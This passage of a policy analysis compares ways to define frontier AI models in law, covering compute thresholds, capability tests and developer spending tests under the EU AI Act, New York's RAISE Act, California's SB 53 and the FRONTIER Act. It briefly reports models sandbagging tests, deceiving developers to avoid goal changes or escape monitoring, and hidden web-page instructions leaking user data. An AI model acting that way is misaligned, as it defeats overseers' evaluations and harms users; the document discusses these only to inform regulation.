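| Discarded runs | does not count | not named | counts |

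The choice of what to count can determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, 1.5 × 10^24 for synthetic data and 4 × 10^24 for abandoned runs. The total is 7 × 10^24 if only pre-training counts and 13.5 × 10^24 if everything does. Under the EU recital, the total is 9.5 × 10^24 without the abandoned runs, just under the EU threshold, but including them puts the model over it.

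Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their real-world example. DeepSeek put the model's direct development cost at less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of R1, the teacher model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. The criticism of this accounting is sound, but the example is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI describes R1 as a further-trained version of V3, so much of the compute behind R1 may already be in V3's total. The wider count would have to triple V3's estimated compute to reach 10^25, and DeepSeek has not published the figures needed to tell whether it would.

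Casper and colleagues make two main exceptions. Developers need not count work that only reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because otherwise safety work could push a model over the threshold. They also need not count free, openly available resources made by others, including open-weight models. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own recent releases should still count, so that it can't publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the earlier work.

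This leaves a gap for distillation. A developer who trained a model on the outputs of a rival's closed model would apparently have to count the queries it paid for, but not the rival's training run. Its compute total could stay low even though much of the model's capability came from the rival's much larger run.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature tried to close that gap with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. According to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Another version of the bill, on the New York State Senate website, had no minimum cost for distilled models.

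At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the second route set a threshold for distilled models at about one-fourteenth of the main one. It would have covered an open-weight model built cheaply from the outputs of a leading closed one. V3's distillation from R1 would not have brought it under this route, because the teacher had to qualify under the first route and R1 did not. A regulator would also have had to prove the distillation, which is difficult when the developer denies it and the teacher's owner has only suspicious query patterns as evidence.

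The $100 million floor could exclude a model that passed the compute test, because at the same prices that sum bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. As chips improved, the compute that $100 million bought would have roughly doubled every two years, so the floor would have acted as a crude automatic adjustment to the compute threshold.

New York has since amended the RAISE Act's definition to follow California's approach, dropping both the cost floor and the distillation route, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies gain a more uniform rule across the two states. But a distilled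 model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, so the amendment removed the provision most likely to cover a cheap open-weight model.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk only through three imperfect correlations: compute with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. They conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger only notification, testing and a few precautions. Lasting safeguards should then depend on the test results, and a developer could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats compute as a filter that complements capability tests.

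EU law already uses a filter of this kind for online platforms. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess their risks, though the threshold is not meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

Using a compute threshold as a filter answers the strongest complaint about over-inclusion, since a harmless model above the threshold faces some tests and paperwork but no ban. It also answers critics who would measure danger directly. Transformer points out that without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that plainly pose no severe risk, and start-ups would struggle to pay for them.

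If a compute filter wrongly includes a model, testing can correct the mistake, but a model that it wrongly leaves out may never be tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That is too harsh for a threshold that is kept up to date, but fair for one set in 2023 and applied to the models of 2026. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as changing its value.

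Failing to catch a dangerous model is especially serious when it is open-weight, because nobody can recall the weights after release. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold for open-weight models for this reason, and because others can train them further. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have included DeepSeek-V3. But by May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so a regulator who set the threshold much lower would soon be testing hundreds of models.

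The filter also depends on knowing how much compute a developer used. This is easier to estimate for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the published files show how many weights the model has and how many it uses per token. Only the amount of data is missing from the formula, and an outsider can estimate a plausible figure. Kimi K3 probably passed 10^25, which would take 16 trillion tokens, about what leading models used in early 2025. It probably did not reach 10^26, which would take 160 trillion tokens, or several times as much compute in later stages as in pre-training. Yet it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking that UK AISI and CAISI had tested.

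An outsider can't tell from the weights how much reinforcement learning, synthetic data or discarded work went into a model, and so can't check the broader totals that the EU recital and Casper and colleagues call for. Cloud records could help, but only if the regulator can get them from whoever owns the chips. Transformer doubts that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model would risk lying to the government about it. That argument is weaker for a company whose final run cost a few million dollars, and it doesn't apply to a company with no legal duty to report.

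Several developers had published too little for Epoch AI to estimate their training compute directly when it searched for models above 10^25 FLOP. It therefore looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of models known to have crossed that line, using capability to estimate compute. Once the weights are public, a regulator could just test the model directly for dangerous capabilities. A compute threshold is useful mainly before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights, and at that stage it works only if the developer reports its training run.

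## Defining the frontier by capability

A capability-based definition classifies models by what they can do, regardless of how much their training cost. It should therefore include near-frontier open-weight models that a compute threshold leaves out. The EU AI Act contains such a definition but in practice relies heavily on compute. Anyone writing a capability-based rule must decide whether the threshold should change as models improve and find tests that a regulator can trust.

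### The argument

The argument has three premises. The first is that the harms frontier rules aim to prevent, such as biological attacks and large-scale hacking, come from what a model can do. The second is that two equally capable models pose similar hazards, no matter who trained them or how much the training cost. The third is that the law should treat similar hazards alike. If all three are true, frontier models should be defined by capability.

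The first premise is sound for misuse, since a model that can't find software flaws can't help anyone exploit them. It is weaker for loss of control, which also depends on what a model tends to do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) include a propensity to deceive users and developers among the frontier risks. Two models could be equally able to deceive people, but one might do it more often.

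The second premise is too strong. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the risk from a model also depends on its access to tools, how its developer releases it and whether users can remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in government tests of hacking ability, but Anthropic can cut off a customer who misuses Opus, while Z.ai can't cut off someone running a downloaded copy of GLM. The argument still works with the weaker premise that capability limits how much harm a model can help someone do. This premise is enough to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but not what their developers should have to do.

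Compute thresholds conflict with the third premise. Maldonado objects that models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. An open-weight example is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which Bommasani and colleagues named among the frontier models of March 2025. With about 32 billion weights, it would have needed some 52 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as leading models typically used at the time.

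An open-weight model four to six months behind the leaders can do most of what they can, so a definition based on capability should normally include it. The definition would still need to specify how close to the leaders a model must be and which abilities count.

### Classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the European Commission (2025) treats in its guidelines as a risk specific to the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

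Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* requires a model to equal or surpass those models. This standard is relative and sets no threshold in months or points. A model four months behind the best one fails if only the best counts as "the most advanced", but passes if the phrase covers the leading group of the past year.

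A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise, but a model below that threshold can still qualify on its abilities. DeepSeek's V3 could therefore qualify even though its training used roughly a third of that compute.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it.
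2. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the class.
4. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

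The Commission consults the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. The first four in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the model's kinds of input and output. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. Several of these criteria describe resources or reach, so even designation, which is meant to catch models that the compute threshold misses, does not measure capability alone.

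*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a rebuttal must rest on the model's capabilities. Maldonado describes this as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Act's wording looks more demanding, because the developer must show that the model presents no systemic risk, and a model can be less capable than the best and still be dangerous. Kimi K3, whose training probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, would be a difficult case. Moonshot could point out that the model never ran arbitrary code in ExploitBench, and the Commission could reply that it ranked alongside GPT-5.5 on a general index.

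The Commission can also add benchmarks and change the threshold. It explains in published answers that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had de-prioritised the designation criteria for that year. As of July 2026, Article 51 still has 10^25 FLOP as its only numerical test. A developer whose model is below that figure therefore has no official score for checking whether the model qualifies.

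### Open-source models under the Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the Act exempts open-source models from only two documentation duties, and the exemption lapses once a model has systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model.

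| Model | Technical documents and information for firms that build on the model | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Extra duties for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk, without a qualifying open licence | required | required | none |
| No systemic risk, with a qualifying open licence | exempt | required | none |
| Systemic risk, under any licence | required | required | required |

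According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, openness provides some transparency but isn't a sufficient reason to exempt a model that presents systemic risk. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* describes a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, meaning applications rather than models. This exemption also has exceptions, including for high-risk uses.

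There is no confirmed case of an open-weight developer notifying the Commission or rebutting the presumption, or of the Commission designating an open-weight model, though such cases may exist. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* mentions information received from providers since August 2025 but gives no names or numbers. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but it is also unconfirmed whether the Commission has done so.

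The first enforcement steps reveal little more. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026 and did not name the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies. Mondaq reports that the AI Office asked the largest group, of more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data, while Arab 48 reports that it asked them about safety and security. Any provider of a general-purpose model can receive such a request, so receiving one would not show that a company's model has systemic risk. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Mistral, a publisher of open-weight models, has done, would not show this either.

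### Definitions without a number

The World Internet Conference's definition of frontier AI is broader than the EU's and has no numerical threshold. The definition, given in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), includes models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains", as well as agents and robots built on them. Birch, the invented model that is mediocre in general but expert at making pathogens, would count if it led its field. The EU class covers only general-purpose models, so a pure biology model could fall outside it however dangerous it was.

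Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also expect the boundary to change with the tools, permissions and operating environment a model has. This is realistic, because a model that can run code and browse a network can do more than the same model in a chat window. But it makes the status of an open-weight model hard to determine, since each person who downloads it chooses the tools. The definition serves its purpose of setting the scope of a survey, but a company deciding whether it must file a safety plan would need to know who decides what is at the frontier, and by which test.

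Maldonado answers the first of those questions in a proposal that the Center for Data Innovation published in August 2026. Congress would direct CAISI, the US government office that tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, to write a definition with advice from the private sector and update it regularly. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, such as mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars. CAISI already runs comparable tests on open and closed models, so it could begin with data from both.

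Maldonado wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and to keep the class to a "relatively small number" of models at today's technological frontier. These aims would conflict once many developers could build a dangerous model. CAISI would then have to let the class grow or leave some of those models out, and the proposal does not specify which.

### A moving line or a fixed one

A hypothetical timeline shows how far the two approaches diverge over two years. The best closed model's score rises by 10 points every six months, and open-weight models match it six months later. A model becomes dangerous at 100 points, which the best closed model reaches in month 0. Cedar, an open-weight model, reaches 100 in month 6, and nobody improves it afterwards. Under the moving 12-month rule of Brundage and colleagues, a model counts as frontier if it scores at least as well as the best closed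 model did a year earlier.

| Month | Best closed model | Newest open-weight model | Score needed under the 12-month rule | Cedar's status under that rule | Open-weight models at or above the danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 80 | not yet released | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 100 (Cedar) | 90 | frontier | 1 |
| 12 | 120 | 110 | 100 | frontier, just | 2 |
| 18 | 130 | 120 | 110 | not frontier | 3 |
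| 24 | 140 | 130 | 120 | not frontier | 4 |

Cedar leaves the moving class just after month 12, six months after its release. Its weights still circulate and its abilities have not declined. They may have grown in practice, because users can fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools. Under a stricter rule that counts only models as capable as the current best, neither Cedar nor any other open-weight model on the timeline would ever have been a frontier model.

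Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops that two Washington research centres ran in 2023, call these the "thicker" and "thin" versions of a moving frontier. They prefer some kind of moving line to a fixed one. They see uncertainty about what increasingly advanced models will do as the main reason for frontier rules, so they think the rules should help governments track those models' progress. By month 18 researchers have had Cedar's weights for a year, so another report on it would probably teach a regulator less than a first report on the newest model.

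An attacker in month 24 would also have little reason to pick Cedar when a model 30 points better is free to download. This defence of the moving line holds only if developers keep publishing. If every open-weight developer stopped after month 6, Cedar would remain the most capable model an attacker could run in private, but the 12-month rule would still drop it on the same date. A new developer could also publish a 105-point model in month 24, above the danger threshold, without ever having had a frontier model under the rule.

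A fixed threshold handles both cases correctly, but the class it defines keeps growing. The timeline has one open-weight release every six months and ends with four models in the class. If ten developers released models at that rate, the class would have 40, plus the closed models. Toner and Fist point out that such a class would come to include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what most people mean by "frontier". A legislature could meet that objection by choosing another name. Maldonado's worry about cost is more serious, since each added model needs attention from a regulator with limited staff.

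The EU combines the two approaches. A model enters the class by comparison with the most advanced models, but it doesn't leave automatically when better models appear. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission had designated Cedar on release, its developer could have applied in month 12. Article 52 leaves open whether progress by other companies is a good enough reason. If it is, the EU's class will behave like a moving one, with some delay.

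### Objections from measurement

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law can refer directly to dangerous properties. They argue that frontier rules are valuable because they let governments gather evidence before such properties appear. The properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A rule that applies only after a dangerous result would therefore start too late to protect a partly trained model from theft.

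This is a good reason not to use capability tests for duties during training. It matters less for the decision to publish weights, which comes afterwards. Moonshot and Z.ai have both launched models before publishing the weights, so developers can already separate completion from publication, and a regulator could require tests in between. Tests will still miss some abilities, because a model's full range may become clearer only once it is on the market (Recital 111), and by then an open-weight model cannot be recalled.

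Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. Extra computing time and software help a model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, and so do extra attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, it has a 41 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts and an 88 per cent chance in 20. A rule based on whether a model "can complete the attack" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. The 88 per cent figure doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed, because a real attacker might be caught after the first failure.

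A regulator can fix the conditions of a capability test, but people who download the weights don't have to keep to them. The test should therefore allow at least as much effort as a serious attacker could make, and the legal threshold should be somewhat below the level considered dangerous. This margin would cover some harmless models, but that seems acceptable for open weights because nobody can recall them.

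A capability rule can also discourage developers from testing their own models, or from testing them thoroughly, if a bad result brings new duties. They have the opposite incentive on general benchmarks, where high scores attract customers. Developers are therefore likely to overstate how close their models are to the frontier and understate how dangerous they are. A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but add that experts dispute how well this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory.

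The usual remedy is to make testing compulsory whatever the developer expects to find, and to let outsiders do it. In their proposal for auditing closed models, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures rather than accept the company's, and to protect their criteria against gaming. They also concede that audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible. Open weights help because, after publication, anyone can repeat the tests and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. A developer who expects that has less to gain from hiding a result. But discovery after publication can only embarrass the company, and the model will already be in circulation.

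Closed models are harder for regulators to check than open-weight ones. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that EU officials had no hands-on access to the most capable closed models, although OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had led to no agreement. The AI Office gained the power to request access for evaluations in August. An open-weight model is just as hard to check until its developer publishes it, so regulators also need this power to test one before release.

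Evaluators may still disagree after careful testing, as they did about Kimi K3. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts don't agree on which properties would be alarming. For that reason, Toner and Fist thought in 2023 that it was premature to write specific tests into law. They suggested that developers first report the tests they already run, and that regulators could turn those tests into requirements over time.

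Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. A law that names the dangerous ability, the test and the official evaluator would remove that source of disagreement, though models close to the threshold would still be hard to classify. Few governments could run the evaluations themselves. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's assessment of 24 countries found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions. Smaller countries would probably have to rely on results from bodies such as CAISI and AISI.

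### Using a cheap proxy to decide which models to test

A two-step rule first uses an easily measured proxy, such as training compute or a public benchmark score, to select models for dangerous-capability testing. The test results then decide which of those models face the full duties. Toner and Fist describe two ways to design such a rule. A regulator can set a narrow criterion and use other criteria to add models, or set a broad one and let developers exempt themselves. The EU does some of both. It can designate models below its compute threshold, and developers can contest the classification of models above it.

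Under the EU's second step, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must persuade the Commission that the model is an exception, so doubt counts against the developer. If a capability test alone decided, the regulator would have to specify in advance how to treat unclear results. There is a good case for following the EU on open-weight models, because a developer can still release a model that was delayed by mistake but can't recall weights once they are out.

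The first step should err towards testing too many models. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and the full test recognises a dangerous model nine times in ten. This invented example ignores false alarms in the full test.

| First step | Dangerous models selected | Harmless models selected | Full tests needed | Dangerous models found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
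| Strict proxy | 9 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 29 | 8.1 |
| Lenient proxy | 10 of 10 | 40 of 90 | 50 | 9 |

The lenient proxy requires 21 more tests and finds about one more dangerous model. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on the cost of a test and the harm that one model could do. If a model could cause mass casualties, a regulator should accept many unnecessary tests.

A compute threshold alone would be a poor first step for open-weight models, since it missed DeepSeek's V3 and probably QwQ-32B. Two triggers, one before training and one after, would work better. A developer planning a large training run would notify the regulator before starting, as the EU already requires. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers allocate compute in advance and so know early that they will cross the threshold. After training, but before publishing any weights, a developer whose model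 scored well enough on a public benchmark would have to submit it for testing, however little compute it had used.

Alder, the capable but harmless model from the earlier example, would be selected for testing because of its benchmark score, and the test would clear it. Birch has a poor general score, so neither trigger would select it if its training run was also small. Selecting it would require a further trigger based on the training data, like the lower compute threshold that the 2023 executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

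The benchmark score that triggers a test must also stay fixed once the regulator has found a dangerous model at that level. On the timeline above, a trigger that followed the 12-month rule would have risen to 120 by month 24 and missed the new developer's 105-point model, while a trigger fixed at 100 would catch it. A fixed trigger would mean more tests each year, but models that passed would face no further duties, so the extra work would fall mainly on the testers. They would also need enough time to finish before the weights are published, and the 11 days Moonshot left between Kimi K3's launch and the promised release of its weights might not be enough.

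## Defining the frontier by developer

Under a developer-based definition, whether the rules cover an open-weight model depends on its developer's revenue, research spending or similar features. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for this approach, but American lawmakers have adopted only part of it. California's law and the leading federal bill apply a size test only to firms that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, so they exclude any open-weight developer whose models stay below that threshold.

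### The case for regulating firms

A law about models has to define what a model is, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this will get harder. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law requires a disclosure for every "new model", developers would have to file paperwork for each small adjustment under a strict reading, but could leave out important changes under a loose one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered firms report at regular intervals instead, which would avoid the need to decide what counts as a new model. Each firm would report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, along with major decisions that are likely to add substantial capability or risk.

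Some risks also come from a firm's conduct and would not show up in tests of its models. A foreign government might steal a badly guarded algorithm and use it to build its own powerful models. An unvetted employee might sabotage the systems that keep a laboratory safe. A company might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the company's staff, strategy and other software.

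Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Alder and Birch, the invented models from earlier, would make such a pair. Testing each model separately could miss the combined risk, whereas a rule for the whole firm could require the developer to consider it. Such a rule works only while one firm controls both models. If the weights of both were public, anyone could combine them, even if different companies had made them.

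Firms are also easier to identify than models, and they change more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier and expect generalist legislators to follow those companies' spending more easily than their training methods. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let regulators concentrate their few experts on the largest developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent is US banking law, which regulates many financial firms as institutions, with duties that vary by size. It does so because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug law starts from the individual product. Drugs are developed slowly, through a process that changes little from year to year, and a pill already on sale rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. Ball and Ramakrishnan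 think AI is more like banking. A widely used AI service faces new attacks all the time, such as hidden instructions on a web page that cause a model to reveal a user's data, so its safety depends on constant monitoring.

The comparison suits closed models better than open-weight ones. Moonshot can't monitor a copy of Kimi K3 running on somebody else's computers, so published weights are somewhat like the pill already on sale. But Moonshot still decides how to train the model, how to test it and whether to publish it. This difference weakens the case for continuous supervision after release more than the case for regulating the firm.

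### A threshold of $1 billion a year

The paper's sample wording covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means building or training models on broad data, with the stated or foreseeable aim that they roughly match or exceed a typical human on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this only as an illustration. A legislature could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

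Because the rule counts planned spending, it would cover a rich newcomer before its first big training run. But $1 billion is a high threshold. At Heim and Koessler's low rental price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a company could carry out 12 such runs in a year for $840 million and stay outside the rule if its other research costs were below $160 million. Few companies could keep those costs so low, since they include staff, data and failed experiments, but a developer with one or two such runs a year could easily stay below the threshold.

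Research spending, like training compute, is an input, so a fixed threshold will cover more firms as the industry grows and miss capable models that better methods have made cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan can partly accept this because they want to watch where new kinds of risk first appear. They concede that dangerous models from firms behind the frontier would need a different response.

An obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in other fields:

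- Company law sometimes lets a court "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for what their company did.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat closely connected businesses as a single employer.
- Banking regulators ask whether the same people control several firms.

They add that evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. This reply is convincing when one owner controls all the pieces, but less so for a partnership between independent firms, where one might supply the chips, another the researchers and a third the data, with nobody in control of the whole. A law could count everything spent on a joint project, but it would need an explicit provision to do so.

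### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers by training compute and then by revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

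Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model that includes details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report such a risk.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments in their model reports and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

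Illinois's SB 315 uses the same 10^26 figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It found that the draft's duties for frontier developers and large frontier developers largely mirrored those in the state laws. Under definitions the state laws share, harm counts as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as a safety incident. These similarities suggest that a developer whose framework satisfies California would have little more to do in Illinois.

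### The FRONTIER Act

The June draft defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, they had changed the test and added a third tier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out these tiers:

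| Tier | Model test | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large | same | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large | same | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

A firm must pass every test in its row, and its affiliates' money counts towards the totals. The 36-month period moves forward each month, so a fast-growing company can enter a higher tier partway through a year. If a firm spends steadily, $1 billion over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The top tier requires about $3.3 billion a year.

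Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a firm can't move down a tier by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. But the bill counts only amounts "attributable to" AI development and gives no formula for dividing shared costs. A firm could still dispute how much of the cost of a data centre counts if the centre both trains models and serves customers.

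The duties accumulate from one tier to the next:

| Duty | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | every frontier developer | every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents | every frontier developer, within 15 days | every frontier developer, within 72 hours |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | large developers | large and very large developers |
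| Summarise risks from internal use | large developers | large and very large developers |
| Pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance | not required | large and very large developers |
| Register with the regulator | not required | large and very large developers |
| Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | not required | very large developers |

An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. For the assessment, a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, and report at least every six months. The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict work on the model, a power that covers frontier developers of every size.

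The duty to report on each new model is weaker for the smallest tier of developers. The report must include any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's framework, but only large developers need a framework, so a smaller developer without one could leave that part empty. Publishing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification if it requires a new risk assessment, so it can trigger a new report.

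The rule on affiliates is meant to stop firms from splitting themselves up, but read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent company owns directly. The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". California's law covers both direct and indirect control, so the omission is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could easily correct it.

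The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House received it on 23 July and referred it to two committees. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this restriction.

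On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision would also require disclosures and audits from companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again in the new Congress.

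The changes reported so far do not affect the three tiers. If the revised version became law, a company could count as large under California law because of its revenue but fall in the lowest federal tier because it spends little on AI. It would have to follow California's stricter rules, so the federal spending test would do less to limit how many firms have heavy duties.

### Whom each test includes

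A firm's revenue comes from all its products and roughly indicates what it can afford to spend. Research spending, which includes salaries, shows how much effort the firm puts into AI. Compute spending covers only chips or computing time.

Suppose that three invented organisations have each trained one model slightly above 10^26 FLOP:

| Organisation | Revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Part of that spent on compute |
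|---|---|---|---|
| Phone maker with a small AI unit | $40 billion | $200 million | $80 million |
| Well-funded laboratory with no sales | none | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| State-backed institute | none | $150 million | none, because it uses a government supercomputer free of charge |

Revenue is a weak indicator of whether a firm is at the frontier. A revenue test of $500 million includes the phone maker, although almost all its income comes from handsets. It leaves out the laboratory, which spends ten times as much on AI, because money from investors isn't revenue. Revenue does have practical advantages, because companies already report it to tax authorities and a firm with high revenue can pay for compliance.

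A research spending test of $1 billion classifies both of these cases correctly, but it excludes the institute. Any test based on what the institute itself pays for compute would also exclude it, because the government covered the largest cost of training and the institute's accounts don't show the size of the run. Counting FLOP would show it, as would valuing the donated computing time at market prices.

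The two spending tests can also give different results. A company that employs 2,000 AI researchers at $500,000 each spends $1 billion on research staff alone. A research spending test would include it even if it trained only small models, whereas a compute spending test would not. But a company may spend heavily on chips just to run finished models for its customers, so legislators would have to limit the compute test to training and research, and regulators would have to check how companies classified their chip spending.

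Combining the tests gives different results again:

| Rule | Phone maker | Laboratory | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | not covered | covered | not covered |
| SB 53 | large frontier developer | frontier developer | frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act | frontier developer | frontier developer | frontier developer |

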